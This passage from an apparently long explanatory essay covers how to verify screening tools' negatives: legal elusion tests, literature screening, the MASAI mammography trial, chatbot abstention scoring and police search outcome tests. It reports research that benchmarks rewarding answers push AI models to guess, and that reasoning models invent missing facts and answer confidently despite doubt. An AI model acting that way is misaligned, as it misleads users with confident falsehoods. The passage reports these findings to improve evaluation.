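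The example is extreme, since it assumes that reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected. But something similar happened in a comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 reviewers worked with conventional software, and the elusion test found no relevant documents in the discard pile, for a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, and by that measure the team had found 64% of the relevant documents. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 74%.

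A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents using 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with the team's 1,123 hours. It flagged more irrelevant documents than the conventional search did. The conventional search had a perfect score on the standard check but missed about three times as many relevant documents as the AI tool.

Some judges now refuse to accept an elusion test alone. In April 2025, the judge in a large US case about insulin prices ordered the defendant to sample all three groups of documents, and the court in a case against Uber made a similar order. Forrest advises lawyers for plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on the companies they sue. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* has five authors, three of whom work for Relativity, a company that sells the software. But it also recommends sampling the whole collection at the end of a search, and Relativity's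 *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes settings for both kinds of test, which leaves cost as the main point of dispute.

### Who checks the checker?

The expert in the Redgrave comparison changed his mind about ten documents he had marked irrelevant after the researchers showed him the AI's reasons for flagging them. If he was right about all ten, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron notes that nobody tested whether the AI's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had marked relevant, so he may have been wrongly persuaded about some of the ten.

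In an elusion test, a checker who misses 12% of relevant documents has little effect on the result. Correcting for the misses would raise the number of relevant documents in the sample from six to about seven, and lower the estimated recall of the better search above from 80% to 78%.

The opposite mistake, marking an irrelevant document as relevant, is much more serious. Almost every document in the sample is irrelevant, so a checker who wrongly marks just 1 in 1,000 of them as relevant will add about three false misses to a sample of 3,000, which could be half of the six. Rereading the documents the checker marked relevant is therefore very worthwhile, and it is quick because there are so few. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest first reading the documents without knowing the original decision, then looking again at every disagreement and recording each change of mind.

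### The same method for research papers

Researchers who review everything published on a question have a similar problem. A database search may return thousands of papers, and software or a simple rule can discard most of the irrelevant ones based on their titles and abstracts. An irrelevant paper that gets through takes someone a few minutes to read, but the researchers may never see a relevant paper that the screen discards.

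*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed research on language models. Rezaee had no colleague to repeat the screening, so he or she checked it using 2,710 records, of which a screening rule had accepted 1,870 and rejected 840. A second rater judged 120 records from each group, in random order and without knowing the rule's decisions.

The reported rates imply that the rater considered 11 of the 120 sampled rejections eligible. The rule rejected 840 records in total, seven times the sample, so it lost an estimated 77 eligible records. By the same method, about 1,170 of the accepted records were eligible. The rule's sensitivity was therefore about 93.8%, meaning it lost about 6.2% of the eligible records.

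The elusion rate here was 9%, about 45 times the rate in the lawsuit example, yet the rule found a larger share of the eligible records than either of those two searches found of their targets. Nearly half of the records were eligible, so there were far more to find, and the 9% applied to a much smaller discard pile.

The 77 is a rough estimate based on 11 records in the sample, and the true number could be from about 40 to 130. Some of the 77 may also be reasonable rejections, because the rule and the rater gave different results for nearly a quarter of the 240 records, and it's often unclear from an abstract whether a paper belongs in a review.

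Checking both groups also mattered for the sensitivity estimate. If Rezaee had added up the 240 records without weighting them, the estimate would have been 87.2%. That is too low, because the sample included 1 in 7 of the rejected records but only about 1 in 16 of the accepted ones, so misses were overrepresented.

None of these checks would reveal papers that the database search never returned. Rezaee checked for those separately, using papers already known to be relevant, many of them from the reference lists of other papers. The search found 145 of 169, or 85.8%. If the search finds 85.8% of relevant papers and screening keeps 93.8% of those, about 80% get through both. Most of the losses happen in the search, so the screening figure alone would leave them out. Following references recovered some of the missing papers, including older ones whose abstracts didn't use the field's current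 vocabulary.

### When to stop reading

Other screening tools rank the unread papers by how relevant they seem, without rejecting any outright, and update the ranking each time a researcher accepts or rejects one. Relevant papers turn up often at first, then rarely. At some point the researcher stops reading and excludes all the papers that are left.

Many researchers stop after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row, such as 100. This takes little effort and is often sensible, but it doesn't prove much by itself. By the rule of three, even after 100 irrelevant papers in a row, up to 3% of similar papers could be relevant. If 10,000 papers remain, that could be 300 papers. The true number is probably far lower, because a good ranking puts the least promising papers last. But if a group of relevant papers uses unfamiliar words, as the older papers in Rezaee's review did, the tool may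 rank all of them near the bottom, and a run of irrelevant papers higher in the ranking won't show that they are there.

The stricter approach is to keep screening until a random sample shows that recall is high enough. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, a researcher needs a random sample that contains 59 relevant papers, all of which the tool has already found (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). If 2% of papers are relevant, the sample needs about 3,000 papers. That is about 3% of a collection of 100,000 but 60% of a collection of 5,000, which defeats much of the purpose of using the tool.

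A fixed target is also a poor measure of a review's quality. Missing five small studies that agree with fifty others does no harm, but missing the one large trial with a different result could reverse the conclusion. Ahmadia and colleagues likewise reject the idea that a document search in a lawsuit is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. They want lawyers to read the missed documents in the sample to see whether those documents have something in common.

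This seems right to me for small collections, where a guarantee takes almost as much work as reading everything. A researcher could stop after a long run of irrelevant papers, read a few hundred random papers from the rest, and resume screening if any is a relevant paper of a kind the tool hadn't found before. Skipping the measurement of recall is harder to justify for a large collection.

### Breast screening and the women who get an all-clear

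In breast screening, over 99% of women don't have cancer, so nearly every correct result is negative. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further scans or a biopsy soon show whether she has cancer. But doctors can't do biopsies on tens of thousands of apparently healthy women to check whether their negative results were right.

Cancer screening programs check clear results by waiting for interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due. If radiologists miss many cancers, some of those will grow, cause symptoms and appear in the records over the next couple of years. This way of checking empty results doesn't depend on anybody choosing to investigate them.

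A Swedish trial called MASAI used this check on AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

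*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
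|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

(The interval cancers are worked out from rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.)

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The all-clears in the AI group were also rarely wrong. About 1 in 630 women who got one had an interval cancer, so the negative predictive value was 99.8%. But that value would still have been 99.2% if the radiologists had given every woman an all-clear without looking. As in the lawsuits, the few wrong all-clears accounted for a substantial share of the cancers, in this case about one in five.

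At least one radiologist looked at every examination and could call a woman back whatever score the software gave her. The software failed to score 368 examinations, and the clinics had two radiologists read those, as is standard, instead of treating them as low-risk. So the trial tested AI as a way to allocate radiologists' time and direct their attention. It did not directly measure how many cancers the software would miss if nobody checked the examinations it scored low.

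### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press text published by ecancer, said that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

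The researchers had set out to show only that AI wouldn't make interval cancers more than 20% more common. The trial showed this, though by a small margin. That is still a very good result given that radiologists did barely half the work. It would be hard to justify keeping the second reader for every examination on the ground that it might be safer.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses. Some weren't visible at the time of screening and grew quickly afterwards, so no radiologist could have found them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers from the earlier mammograms, which suggests that at least some left visible signs. The count also omits any slow-growing cancer that a radiologist missed but that caused no symptoms for two years. Both problems affect the two groups in the same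 way, so they matter more for the 80.5% figure than for the comparison.

Random assignment provides a second check that doesn't require follow-up. With over 50,000 women in each, the groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If radiologists found more in one group, they must have missed fewer there. That is why the researchers could already describe the AI as safe after the first 80,000 women, when they knew only that the number of cancers found hadn't fallen.

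The two checks don't fully agree. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17, but they fell only to 82. Part of the gap could be luck, since the AI group may have started with somewhat more cancers. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have been discovered only after two years, or never.

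Finding a dangerous cancer three years early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have troubled her leads to unnecessary surgery. Screening programmes call the second kind of finding overdiagnosis. Sensitivity doesn't measure it, because detecting a harmless cancer also counts as a success.

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered. They were mainly small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of cancer confined to the milk ducts didn't increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should help settle the question. If AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer cancers, especially advanced ones, in the same women next time. If it found cancers that would never have grown, the number of advanced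 cancers should hardly change.

### Letting AI dismiss examinations

Some researchers want to let AI dismiss the lowest-risk examinations without any radiologist reading them. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this and calculated an upper bound on the prevalence of cancer among the women whose examinations it dismissed.

One study used existing mammograms with known outcomes. The researchers used a fifth of the cases to choose a threshold that kept at least 98% of the cancers for a radiologist to read. They then applied the same threshold to the other cases and counted the cancers among those the model dismissed. They counted each woman once, however many images she had.

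The model dismissed 19.7% of 4,797 mammogram cases from Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada. The 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among the dismissed cases was 0.70%, which is the bound that one cancer in about 947 cases would give. The model dismissed 14.3% of a second collection, from the United States and Australia, with an upper bound of 1.06%. A model with standard training couldn't reach the 98% target on the Canadian cases, so the new method seems to help.

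The value of a 0.70% bound depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. About 2.5% of the Canadian cases and 4.1% of the others had cancer, but in the AI group of the Swedish trial the figure was only about 0.8%, even with interval cancers included. If a clinic with patients like those in the Swedish trial dismissed women at random, about 0.8% of those dismissed would have cancer, so a guarantee of no more than 0.70% is hardly better than random dismissal.

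The model itself would probably do much better. If it missed the same small share of cancers in ordinary screening, about 1 in 3,000 dismissed women would have cancer. But researchers would need many more cases to show this. To get the 99% upper bound down to 0.1%, they would need about 4,600 dismissed women, none with cancer. If the model dismissed a fifth of women, they would have to test it on about 23,000.

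The test material also has some verification bias. In the US and Australian collection, an examination counted as a cancer found by screening only if a radiologist had judged it abnormal and a laboratory had confirmed the cancer. Testing the model on these cases shows how often it would dismiss cancers that radiologists catch, but shows little about the cancers they overlook, which may be the hardest for the model too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected about 70% of cancers, even with two readers, so a sizable share is overlooked.

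### What follow-up costs, and where it is impossible

The Swedish follow-up cost little per woman because a cancer registry already recorded the diagnoses. But the final results came out almost five years after the first woman joined, and they apply to version 1.7.0 of the software. A company that updates its product every year will always be selling a version that nobody has followed up for that long. The trial also needed about 100,000 women, because interval cancers are so rare that a smaller trial couldn't have ruled out a 20% increase in them.

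Checking a random sample directly is quicker, but it may be unacceptable when the check itself can harm people. A lawyer can read 3,000 discarded emails without hurting anybody, but to find ten missed cancers at the Swedish rate, doctors would need to investigate roughly 6,000 women with clear results. Nearly all of them would go through extra scans or biopsies for no benefit to themselves.

Nobody can go back and check the cases a tool passed over if they weren't kept. British police cameras delete the faces they don't match, and stadium visitors take their bags home. The stadium can at least open a random sample of cleared bags at the gate. To do the same, police would have to stop random people in the street and ask for identification, which most people would find much worse than the occasional missed suspect.

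Keeping the cases a tool passed over doesn't help if nobody can find out whether the tool was right. A journal can store every paper that its AI detector passed, but an editor who rereads one usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. An author who broke the rules has every reason to deny it, and there will be no registry to check two years later. The journal can plant papers of known origin among the submissions, but the detector may catch those more easily than papers whose authors are trying to hide their use of AI.

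## How often AI models decline to answer, and whether they should

A chatbot is easier to check than an AI detector because anyone can ask it questions with known answers and count how often it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or gives no answer. It is harder to decide how often it should have given no answer.

### Abstention, refusal and denial

Suppose you ask a chatbot who was the first woman to chair a certain parish council. If it replies that it doesn't know, it is abstaining. If it replies that it can't discuss politicians, it is refusing on policy grounds, and you would get the same reply even if it could name her. It might also reply that no woman has ever chaired the council. That reply doesn't give you a name either, but it is an answer, and it could be false.

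A count of declined answers is hard to use if it mixes different reasons for declining. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search engines in February 2025. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Google's Gemini declined to identify news excerpts that seemed to be about politics, even when the publisher let Google's crawler read its site. Those replies reflect Google's rules about elections, so a better search engine would not have reduced their number.

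Replies that deny a question's premise are also difficult to classify. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright, but they count a reply as abstention if it points out that the question rests on a false assumption. That is reasonable for their purpose, since the questioner still gets no direct answer. But a tester who grades such replies as correct or incorrect factual claims will report a lower abstention rate for the same model.

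### When declining is the better choice

The standard rule for declining uncertain cases comes from C. K. Chow, whom Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, credits with formalising the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Say that a wrong answer costs E, abstaining costs A and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. Answering is therefore the better choice when

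p > 1 − A/E

If a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes and looking the answer up takes 10, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If looking it up takes as much time as a wrong answer wastes, the cut-off falls to zero and the chatbot should always guess.

Moving the cut-off changes the model's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 1,000 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% for 500 of them, 80% for 200, 60% for another 200 and 20% for the last 100.

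| Answers only when more than this sure | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 475 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 75% | 70% | 635 | 65 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 755 | 145 | 16.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 775 | 225 | 22.5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage shows that this model's error rate falls steadily as it answers fewer questions. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat, because it would get about 22.5% of its answers wrong however many questions it skipped. The shape of the curve shows how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The cut-off only picks a point on the curve, much as the threshold does in a face search.

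### How scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way to build Chow's rule into a test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a level of confidence that the testers choose and state in the question. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

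This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this level, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and the same model should answer because its expected score is 0.2 points. At a penalty of 3, the model in the table would score 440 points if it answered only when more than 75% sure. It would score less with any of the other cut-offs, and only 100 if it answered everything.

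Most tests have no such penalty. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining scores the same as being wrong. The model then gets its highest score, 775, by answering everything. Of its last 100 answers, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, but the wrong ones don't lower its score. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests, or picks the version with the highest score, will end up with a model that guesses.

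Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give some, but its grading guide suggested that an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing invented facts. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than not answering when the search fails. Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always work either. When the researchers gave an open-source model that instruction and asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

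"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more tests for invented facts would not help much, since developers would still compete on the main benchmarks. It recommends changing how those benchmarks are scored, so that wrong answers are penalized, and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Any particular confidence level is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong football score. But if the level is stated, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. If testers don't disclose the penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher will depend on how large the penalty is.

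The paper argues from incentives and doesn't test whether models trained under the new scoring would guess less. I still find the argument convincing, partly because experiments on AI training support it.

### How often the leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that runs it. This scoring is Kalai's rule with t set to 0.5. Results run from −100 to 100.

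Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the company reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

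These rates are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy, because a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, often guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it didn't get right.

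| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of responses that weren't correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | below 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | at most about 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | at most about 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | at most about 66% |

(Astra's accuracy was second only to Fable's. The last three limits follow from the net scores, because no model except Fable scored above 64. If Carbon had been right on more than about 68% of the questions, its few wrong answers would have left it with a higher score than that.)

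Whether you should prefer Fable or Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If Carbon's accuracy is 68%, its upper limit, it gets about 3.5% of all the questions wrong. Fable would then score higher as long as each wrong answer lost less than about 1.3 points. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 57 and Fable 43. If Carbon's accuracy is lower than 68%, the penalty would have to be larger than 1.3 points for Carbon to score higher than Fable.

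The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies, also matters. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Comparing one model at medium effort with another at maximum could therefore mislead a buyer about which is more cautious.

The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. A new version learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline and is otherwise unchanged. It still makes 10 errors, but its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall intelligence index, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. The new version would gain 1 point for accuracy and lose about 0.8 for appearing to guess more.

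The term "guess" is loose here too. If a model learned a false date from its training data and gives it with high confidence, that answer counts towards the rate just as a wild guess does.

Even so, a drop in the hallucination rate can show real progress when accuracy stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a newer and harder set of questions, so it doesn't show that the model got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post gave a far lower rate for GPT-6 Astra, first 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. The gap between 2% and 51% must come mostly from different questions or a different definition, so anyone who quotes such a rate needs to say which questions and definition were used.

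### Questions that nobody could answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about facts on record, so each has an answer the model could have known. AbstentionBench includes over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with others that do. In one, the model must work out a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues also created unanswerable questions by deleting necessary facts from ordinary mathematics and science problems.

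Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, to catch models that abstained too often. Precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

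Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the versions they came from. The reasoning models often made up the missing fact and carried on. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. Letting a model reason for longer raised its accuracy on problems with a solution, but either lowered its abstention on problems without one or left it unchanged.

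This is the best evidence here for the argument about scoring. The researchers also tested one family of models after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded answers that could be verified as correct. They suspect the reward caused the drop, but they didn't vary it to find out. Telling the models when not to answer made them abstain more, with little loss of precision.

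Another AI model marked the answers and agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The results are also old for this field. The drop from 92% to 51% on AA-Omniscience suggests developers have since learned to reduce guessing, at least for factual questions.

A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem couldn't be solved, but didn't act on them. If so, developers only need to connect the signal to the reply, which is easier than fixing models that can't tell. Newer tests also make abstention easier to count. Artificial Analysis's index for models that make quick decisions includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, so nobody has to judge whether a vague paragraph amounts to "I don't know".

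### AI search engines in early 2025

The Tow Center's test shows how bad the problem was before most of these efforts. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search engines, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each engine for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

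The AI search engines gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and never declined. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1 point, it would have scored at most −68, while declining every query would have scored 0. The paid versions of two products got more right than the free versions, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

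Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered. Declining was the right response when a publisher had blocked a company's crawler, but no publisher had blocked Copilot's, so, as CJR points out, it should have been able to reach all the articles. Its many abstentions were therefore search failures, though they were better than ChatGPT's many errors. The researchers ran each query only once on each engine, so a second run might have given somewhat different counts.

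### What an abstention rate can hide

How often a model abstains can change a lot while its skill at the task barely changes. Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, studied software that looks at pictures of the buttons and links on a web page and picks the one to click, or "none of these". Li tested copies of the software saved at different points in one training run. On the 81 cases where "none" was the right answer, the abstention rate swung between 27% and 94%, while accuracy at ranking the options stayed between 90% and 93%.

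The cause was a drift in the scores relative to the threshold for abstaining. Suppose three buttons score 5, 3 and 1, and the software abstains if the best score is below 4. It picks the first button. If further training lowers every score by 2, the first button is still the best, but the software abstains because that button now scores only 3. Most of the training examples contained a right option, and once the software had learned to answer them, they did little to keep the overall level of the scores steady. Only the few examples where the right answer was "none" still did so.

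Li set the cut-off separately for each saved copy so that each abstained on about the same share of cases. This cut the spread in abstention rates from 16.5 percentage points to 4.9. Matching the shares makes comparisons between models fairer, but in real use the right share depends on the base rate. If a website redesign removed many of the buttons, a model should abstain more often, which a fixed share wouldn't allow.

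A tool can also abstain because of gaps in the data it searches. In *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for power grids that estimates how long a short circuit can last before the generators fall out of step. It looks up past cases in which the same lines were switched on and off, and abstains if there are none.

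The tool gave an estimate for 73.5% of 322,823 records in seven months of data from Slovenia's grid operator. It gave one for nearly all records from an artificial grid whose lines never changed. The Slovenian grid used 1,785 different switching arrangements in those months, and 1,049 of them appeared only once, so no other case could match them.

The 73.5% figure overstates coverage because it lets the tool match a record to cases that came later. When the researchers allowed only earlier cases, coverage fell to 56.3%, though the average error on the records the tool could still answer rose by only 10%. If the operator had stopped adding new cases at some point, the tool would have had no match for at least 97% of the grid states that came later. To fill these gaps, the operator would need to simulate more cases or accept matches that are close but not exact, since better software of the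 same kind wouldn't help.

In the same study, at a limit of 100 milliseconds, the tool passed 40% of grid states on for a full simulation because it lacked at least one estimate, and none of those states turned out to be unsafe. The simulations were unnecessary in hindsight, but abstaining wasn't a mistake, because a missing estimate doesn't indicate whether the grid is safe. A grid engineer who took the missing estimates to mean the grid was safe would have been right only by luck.

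The test set can also hide bad abstention. Wu studied a system in which a language model reads the sources on a case one at a time and votes on labels, and a fixed rule reports any label with enough votes. The system can report no label at all, which Wu considers one of its advantages. But the test set excluded every case where the correct output was no label. Every empty result therefore counted as a failure, and the test couldn't show whether the system abstains when it should. A system that could not abstain would score no worse. When no label has enough votes, Wu's system can also fall back on the most common label among closed cases, which on this test set could only turn failures into successes.

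The omission matters because Wu found a flaw in the voting rule. The rule counts two votes for a label whether two of three sources support it or two of six, even though four sources failed to support it in the second case. In Wu's worked example, the label has about a 39% chance of being right in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. The rule therefore reports too many labels when there are many sources, and cases with no right label would show this most clearly.

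### What to report beside the rate

An evaluator who publishes an abstention rate should say which replies counted as abstentions, and report refusals and denials separately. The evaluator should also report coverage and the share of answers that were wrong, preferably at several cut-offs, so that readers can see how the two change together and choose the cut-off that suits them. It takes little work to add accuracy, the effort setting, any penalty mentioned in the instructions, and the number of test cases that had no right answer, with the share of those on which the model abstained. If a tool relies on an archive, the evaluator should also count how many abstentions came from missing records and how many from low confidence.

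Needless abstentions are harder to identify, because someone has to find out what the model would have answered. For a chatbot, the simplest way is to ask the declined questions again and insist on a best guess. Suppose two models each decline 30 of 100 questions. When pressed, the first answers 2 of the 30 correctly and the second answers 24 correctly. The first model was right to decline, while the second was probably too cautious.

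The 24 declined questions that the second model would have answered correctly shouldn't all count as mistakes. A calibrated model that is 60% sure of its answers will get 60% of them right if pressed, but at a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer it should still decline. A model declines too much if the share it would get right is above t, the confidence level that suits the task. The second model would get 80% right, which is above the 75% threshold, so answering all 30 questions would have gained it 24 points and lost it 18. If the task called for 90% confidence, the penalty would be 9 points, and the same 30 answers would have lost it 30 points overall.

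## What search records show about the operators

Search records can show whether a tool finds little because officers use it badly, but they are easy to misread because careful officers with difficult cases also get many empty results.

### Judging searchers by their success

Economists sometimes use an outcome test, which uses how often searches succeed to infer how much suspicion the searchers required. If police search one group's cars on a hunch and another group's only with good reason, their searches of the first group's cars should succeed less often.

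Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this idea to 1,590 searches on a Maryland highway. Black drivers made up 18% of drivers on the road and 63% of those searched. Police found drugs in 34% of their searches of Black drivers and 32% of their searches of white drivers. Prejudiced officers would have searched Black drivers even when they had little chance of finding anything, which should have lowered the success rate. The economists concluded that the searches showed no prejudice against Black drivers compared with white drivers, even though police searched Black drivers far more often than their share of drivers would predict. The success rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which suggests that police searched them on weaker grounds.

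The main objection is that a success rate is an average, while an officer's standard shows only in the weakest cases the officer is willing to search. Suppose police search cars from two groups of drivers:

| Chance that the car contains drugs | Group A cars searched | Group B cars searched |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 80 | 40 |
| 2% | 0 | 50 |
| All searches | 100 | 150 |
| Searches that find drugs | 20 | 41 |
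| Success rate | 20% | 27% |

Police might search people in group B on a 2% chance of finding something, but search people in group A only if the chance is at least 10%. Under an outcome test, police would still appear to be harder on group A, because searches of group A succeed less often. Group B has more obvious cases, which raise its overall success rate even though 50 of its searches had only a 2% chance of success.

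Knowles and colleagues answered this with a model in which drivers react to the police. If one kind of driver often carries drugs, police search more of them, and those drivers start carrying less, until every kind of driver worth searching is equally likely to have drugs. The average success rate is then the same as the rate in borderline cases, because no obvious cases are left. This might be roughly true of professional smugglers, but it isn't true of face searches, because a burglar can't remove his old arrest photograph from the database when police start searching more.

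*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) proposed a different solution, the threshold test, which uses how often police search as well as how often those searches succeed. In records of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, searches of white drivers succeeded 32% of the time and searches of Black drivers 29%, so an outcome test would find only a small difference. But police searched 5.4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 3.1% of the white drivers.

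The threshold test assumes that, within each group, drivers' chances of being found with something illegal if searched follow a curve of a certain general shape. For each group and police department, it then fits the curve and the cut-off that best reproduce both the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeeded. The typical estimated cut-off for Black drivers was about half that for white drivers. This result depends partly on the assumed shape, because nobody knows what was in the cars that police didn't search.

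### Applying the test to face searches

The same logic applies to AI tools. If two squads handle similar cases with similar pictures and the same software, and one gets a fifth as many leads per search, someone should look at what that squad is searching for. But this comparison can mislead in more ways than it can with cars.

A car search usually finds any drugs in the car, but a face search can miss someone who is in the database. Suppose two squads each run searches for people, 20% of whom are in the database. The first squad works in a well-lit shopping centre, where the software finds 90% of those who are in the database, so 18% of its searches produce leads. The second relies on dark street footage, where the software finds only 30% of them, so 6% of its searches produce leads. Under an outcome test, the second squad's officers would look worse only because of the street lighting.

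A good reason to search also doesn't imply a good chance of success. Police who search a car for drugs suspect that the drugs are in the car. A detective with footage of a murder suspects that the person in it is the killer, but a search of arrest photos can succeed only if police have arrested that person before. The detective should run the search even at a 2% chance of success, because it takes little effort and the crime is serious.

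The test also has to use confirmed leads, because a search with a loose threshold often returns a face even when the person isn't in the database. At the loosest threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's table, the share of searches that returned a face would fall only from 39% to 34% if officers started searching for people who were nearly seven times less likely to be in the database.

A threshold test would also need the number of images officers could have searched but chose not to, which search logs don't record. A force could estimate this number by counting the case files in a random sample that contain a usable picture of an unknown person.

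### Failed searches in libraries

Librarians have studied failed searches for decades, and their logs are a useful comparison because hardly anyone has a motive to misuse a library catalogue. Peters (1989), in *When Smart People Fail*, examined the log of a university library's computer catalogue in Missouri and found that about 40% of searches returned nothing. Roughly two in five of those failed searches were for items that weren't in the catalogue, and about one in five involved typing or spelling mistakes.

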